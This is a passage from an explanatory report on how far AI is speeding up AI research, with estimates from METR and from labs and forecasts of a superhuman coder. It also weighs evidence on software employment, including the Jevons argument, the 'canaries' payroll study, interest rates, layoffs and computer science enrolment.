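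The figure of 2.83 barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the two were strong complements, researchers would move time away from coding, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce 8 times the code. With more time for other work, their total output would still rise 2.75 times. If code were a good substitute for other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.2 times per hour would be enough to produce 8 times the code, and total output would rise 3.07 times. Demirer and colleagues' much lower elasticity doesn't contradict this, because it concerns how well code replaces human effort at the next stage of production, such as review.

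Counting lines of code is a much bigger weakness. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times the code, and the square root of that is 2.1. Some of the extra code is also low-value work that people would otherwise have skipped, and researchers may spend more time coding because it has become fun.

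AI probably speeds up the most important code less than the rest. After adjusting for that, Kwa estimated a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, and he settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. Any help with reading, writing or planning would add to that.

Some of his colleagues think this relies too heavily on one number. Nate Rush found a twofold gain for researchers plausible but suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy, with about half of it nearly worthless. That leaves roughly 2.7 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then make researchers 1.6 times as productive and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. His calculation is useful mainly for showing how an eightfold rise in code can less than double the pace of progress.

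### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR has since looked for the effect in how fast models improve. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

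Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

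METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

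If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Kwa's 1.77, but Kwa estimated how much faster Anthropic finds improvements, whereas a model's score also depends on how much compute goes into training it. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have become far more than 2.8 times as productive. For capabilities to advance twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, methods would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

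Tadepalli thinks this kind of reasoning gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers faster. Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, but the size of AI's contribution is still a guess.

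Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so agents handled only about one in eight alone.

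In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, which here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because if progress gets harder every year, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. Kavukcuoglu's interview remark is weaker evidence than a report with a measured trend.

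### Forecasts of a superhuman coder

Forecasters use the term "superhuman coder" for an AI that does the coding work of the best engineers at a leading AI company, faster and more cheaply. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, such an AI arrives in March 2027. They presented this as a particularly likely course of events, though some of them expected it to take longer.

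Near the end of 2025, the AI 2027 team moved their estimates back to around 2030, mainly because they assumed in their new model that AI would speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland made their estimates about a year and a half earlier, roughly 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. The length of the tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. Cotra wrote in November that METR's findings at Anthropic, taken at face value, suggest much earlier dates than the AI 2027 team had projected.

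Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects automation to take longer. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has argued that progress depends on experiments and compute as well as researchers, so automating the researchers' work would help less than many people expect. AI could also become a superhuman coder many years before it reaches full automation, which is a much broader milestone.

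March 2027 now looks too early. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents could be expected to finish without help rose from about 23 percent to 46 percent. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, that share will reach about 64 percent by March. This forecast rests on only two data points, but even if the rise were much faster, the projects that take the best engineers weeks or months would still remain to be automated. A date around 2028 fits better with the current failures, provided that the acceleration METR measured continues and extends to work without clear answers.

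## Whether cheaper code means fewer software jobs

The number of software developers in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much more slowly than before, and companies are hiring fewer young developers. AI probably explains part of this. Whether AI will eventually shrink the profession depends on how much more software people buy when software gets cheaper, and on how much of the work still needs an engineer.

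### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, so steam power got cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that total coal consumption rose. Optimists about programming jobs think cheaper code will likewise increase demand for engineers. Osmani, in *The Efficiency Paradox*, argues that greater efficiency uncovers demand that used to be too expensive to serve. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, contrast software with farming. People can eat only so much, so machines that raised farm output destroyed most farm jobs. But they see no sign of a ceiling on the demand for software, and point out that a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of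 code.

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose AI makes each engineer g times as productive, and the price of software falls in step, to 1/g of its old level. Let ε (epsilon) be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Buyers then want g^ε times as much software. Since each engineer now produces g times as much, the number of engineers changes by a factor of

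g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles (g = 2), employment falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5. The gains so far are smaller than a doubling. If g is 1.3, in line with the 30 percent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimated, employment falls by 12 percent when ε is 0.5 and rises by 14 percent when ε is 1.5.

Nobody has a good measurement of ε for software. Crane and Soto (2026) write in *AI and Coder Employment* that it isn't clear in advance whether demand is elastic enough for jobs to grow. They think growth is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Employment could therefore fall first and recover later. The flat use of new apps is a bad sign for consumer software, but it is weak evidence about the programs companies build for themselves.

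Optimists mostly rely on history. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 2.25 million software developers plus 250,000 programmers in 2025. Better programming tools didn't prevent that growth. But over those thirty years computers became far cheaper and the internet created new industries, so we can't infer from the fivefold rise what cheaper programming would have done by itself.

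The model's assumptions are also generous. It assumes that prices fall in step with productivity, which happens only if engineers' time is the whole cost of software and competition passes all the savings on to buyers. If engineers account for half the price, doubling their productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. Employment would then fall by 23 percent even with ε at 1.5, and would grow only if ε were above 2.4. The model also holds wages fixed and assumes that the same kind of worker makes the extra software. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj doubts this last assumption and expects most of the new software to come from people who don't think of themselves as engineers. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Rutt expects that total employment may rise while some current developers lose their jobs.

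The Jevons argument fails if making software needs no human labour. Steam engines always burned some coal, however efficient they became, but if AI can do the entire job, customers can order far more software without anybody hiring an engineer. The formula does not work in this case, because as g grows without limit it predicts endless hiring whenever ε is above 1.

### Young workers and the "canaries" paper

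*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI already affects jobs. The three Stanford economists use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

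Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

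Earlier versions of the paper had headline figures of 13 percent, with data to July 2025, and 16 percent, with data to September. Those figures came from a different measure, a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. On the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in eleven months, rather than the 6 points suggested by comparing the headline figures.

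The first version of the paper reported in August 2025 that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) also gives a 20 percent fall for young developers. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the series monthly, described large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

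Employment of young people in occupations highly exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Separations, which include both dismissals and resignations, became less common after 2022, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The difference was in hiring, so a would-be programmer was more likely to miss out on a first job than to lose one. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to refine or check their own work.

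Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for caution. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 13 points by mid-2020 relative to the least exposed fifth and has since fallen about 30, so nearly half of the fall only reversed the early pandemic gain. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees reduces the gap since 2022 from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college.

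The pattern is also weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. This makes the finding more believable for software than for the economy as a whole.

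### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The main rival explanation is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) recounts. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that newcomers usually suffer most in a slowdown, because companies stop hiring and fewer employees quit, so fewer positions open up. The timing fits this explanation, since job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to the summary of their work in engineeringprompts' *AI and jobs*. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but anyone can check the dates. They also accept that AI may do more harm to young workers later.

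Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. In their August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. This is a good answer, but their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies that relied on investors.

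Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also conceded part of the critics' case. Once they adjust for what was happening to each firm, the decline among exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that factors other than AI at least partly caused the earlier losses, and that the steep fall among young developers has several causes. Swedish data also count against an early AI effect. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's launch, and an analysis published in ProMarket of the country's job advertisements found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline in postings.

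Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by leaving out technology firms and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap hardly shrank, which is good evidence that over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the pattern across the economy. But data that excludes developers can't show why developers are struggling.

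Remote work is another possible cause, perhaps because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) notes that employment rates since 2019 have fallen slightly more for young people without degrees than for young graduates, although the jobs of those without degrees are less exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, but some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was available. Unemployment figures can miss part of the problem, however, because a computer science graduate who settles for a job in a shop counts as employed.

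Interest rates and over-hiring probably caused most of the first drop in junior developer hiring, and AI has probably added to it since about 2024.

### How many developers have jobs

Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve studied programmers of all ages. They used a monthly government survey of households to count "coders", people in occupations where programming is an important skill. There were about 5.8 million coders in November 2022. Their number had been growing by 4.9 percent a year until then, and has since grown by about 1 percent.

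Crane and Soto checked whether this was just a slump in the industries that employ coders by calculating how fast coder jobs would have grown if coders had kept the same share of jobs in every industry. Since ChatGPT's release, actual growth has fallen short of that by about 3 percentage points a year more than it did before. This extra shortfall adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Over-hiring by technology companies can't easily explain it, unless those companies had hired too many coders in particular. Crane and Soto warn against saying that AI eliminated these jobs, since many of these coders probably found other work, and a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive may have contributed.

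The slowdown is clear, but its cause is less clear, partly because the timing is ambiguous here too. The shortfall grew mainly from mid-2024, which fits an AI explanation, but a statistical test put one break in the trend in June 2022. Crane and Soto suspect that the test mixed up ChatGPT's effect with the end of the pandemic. Their result also often loses statistical significance under a broader or narrower definition of coders.

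Vacancies for developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. In October 2026, Tech Times UK reported a 15 percent rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. The following month, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled across more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. The number of open engineering roles at these companies grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the year before the report, and it was lower than in March. Both reports may be right, because most software engineers work outside the technology industry.

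Hiring looks worse than openings. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 in 2022, the peak year. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44 percent while hiring has fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. But companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI can encourage this. In that case, openings overstate demand and hiring is the better guide.

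### Deciding, delivering and "AI layoffs"

Narayanan and Kapoor think the profession will survive because writing code was never the main obstacle. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing (designing and writing it) and delivering, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for the result. AI has reduced the work of executing, but they expect deciding and delivering to stay human even as AI improves. Once AI can make a decision well, it can do so for every competitor, and companies will compete over harder decisions that still need people. Delivery needs somebody who is accountable, and society can require that through law and professional norms whatever AI can do.

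Studies have found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, an engineer would be 1.1 times as productive at the low end and 2.6 times at the high end. With an elasticity of demand (ε) of 0.5, the Jevons formula gives job losses of 5 percent and 38 percent, respectively. The work that still needs humans could therefore keep the profession from disappearing without preventing deep job cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for more engineers, but that depends on demand being elastic, which they infer mainly from history.

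They are also too sure that the outer layers will keep needing people. People still contribute to 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, which supports their view. But at the company that doubled its pull requests, human review became less common while AI review spread to most of the code. Some people are needed for accountability, but nobody knows how many.

Their case against blaming layoffs on AI is stronger. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap blamed AI for most of its 1,000 cuts in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to AI, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to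 a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, but many of their executives boast about AI to investors.

However, a shortage of genuine AI layoffs doesn't show that AI has had no effect on jobs. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, it is cheaper to stop replacing people who leave than to fire them, and the payroll data show this kind of decline in hiring. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. They treat this as evidence that executives believe the hype. But even if the executives are mistaken about AI, those jobs are gone, at least until employers find that they need the people after all. Crane and Soto likewise note that firms may freeze hiring before AI has made anyone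 more productive.

### India's IT services firms

India's large IT companies are a hard test for the Jevons argument, because they have traditionally charged foreign clients by the number of people on a project. If AI lets fewer people do the work, clients will ask for lower bills at once, while new orders may take years. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its headcount fell from about 613,000 that June to 582,000 in December. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and blamed a mismatch of skills. The cuts fell mainly on middle and senior staff, whereas the American losses are among beginners. Over the same six months, its rival Infosys grew from about 324,000 employees to 337,000, and it planned to recruit 20,000 graduates that financial year. C.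 Vijayakumar, who heads HCLTech, said in February 2025 that he was challenging his teams to deliver twice the revenue with half the people. The headcounts don't yet show a collapse across the industry, but companies that met that target would no longer be growing by adding staff.

### Computer science students and teachers

American students have started to turn away from computer science. Enrolment in the subject across the University of California fell 3 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025, and 62 percent of computing departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025 reported fewer undergraduates. Some of these students moved to other technical subjects. Enrolment grew at only one University of California campus, San Diego, which had just opened a degree in AI. Teachers are also changing their courses, and in autumn 2025 Stanford offered a class built around coding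 agents, The Modern Software Developer. Magdalena Balazinska, who directs the University of Washington's computer science school, said that year that coding, which she defined as translating a precise design into instructions, was dead, but that her school had always trained software engineers rather than coders. Employers seem to want people who can judge an agent's work, and most engineers learned to judge code in junior jobs, which companies are now filling less often.
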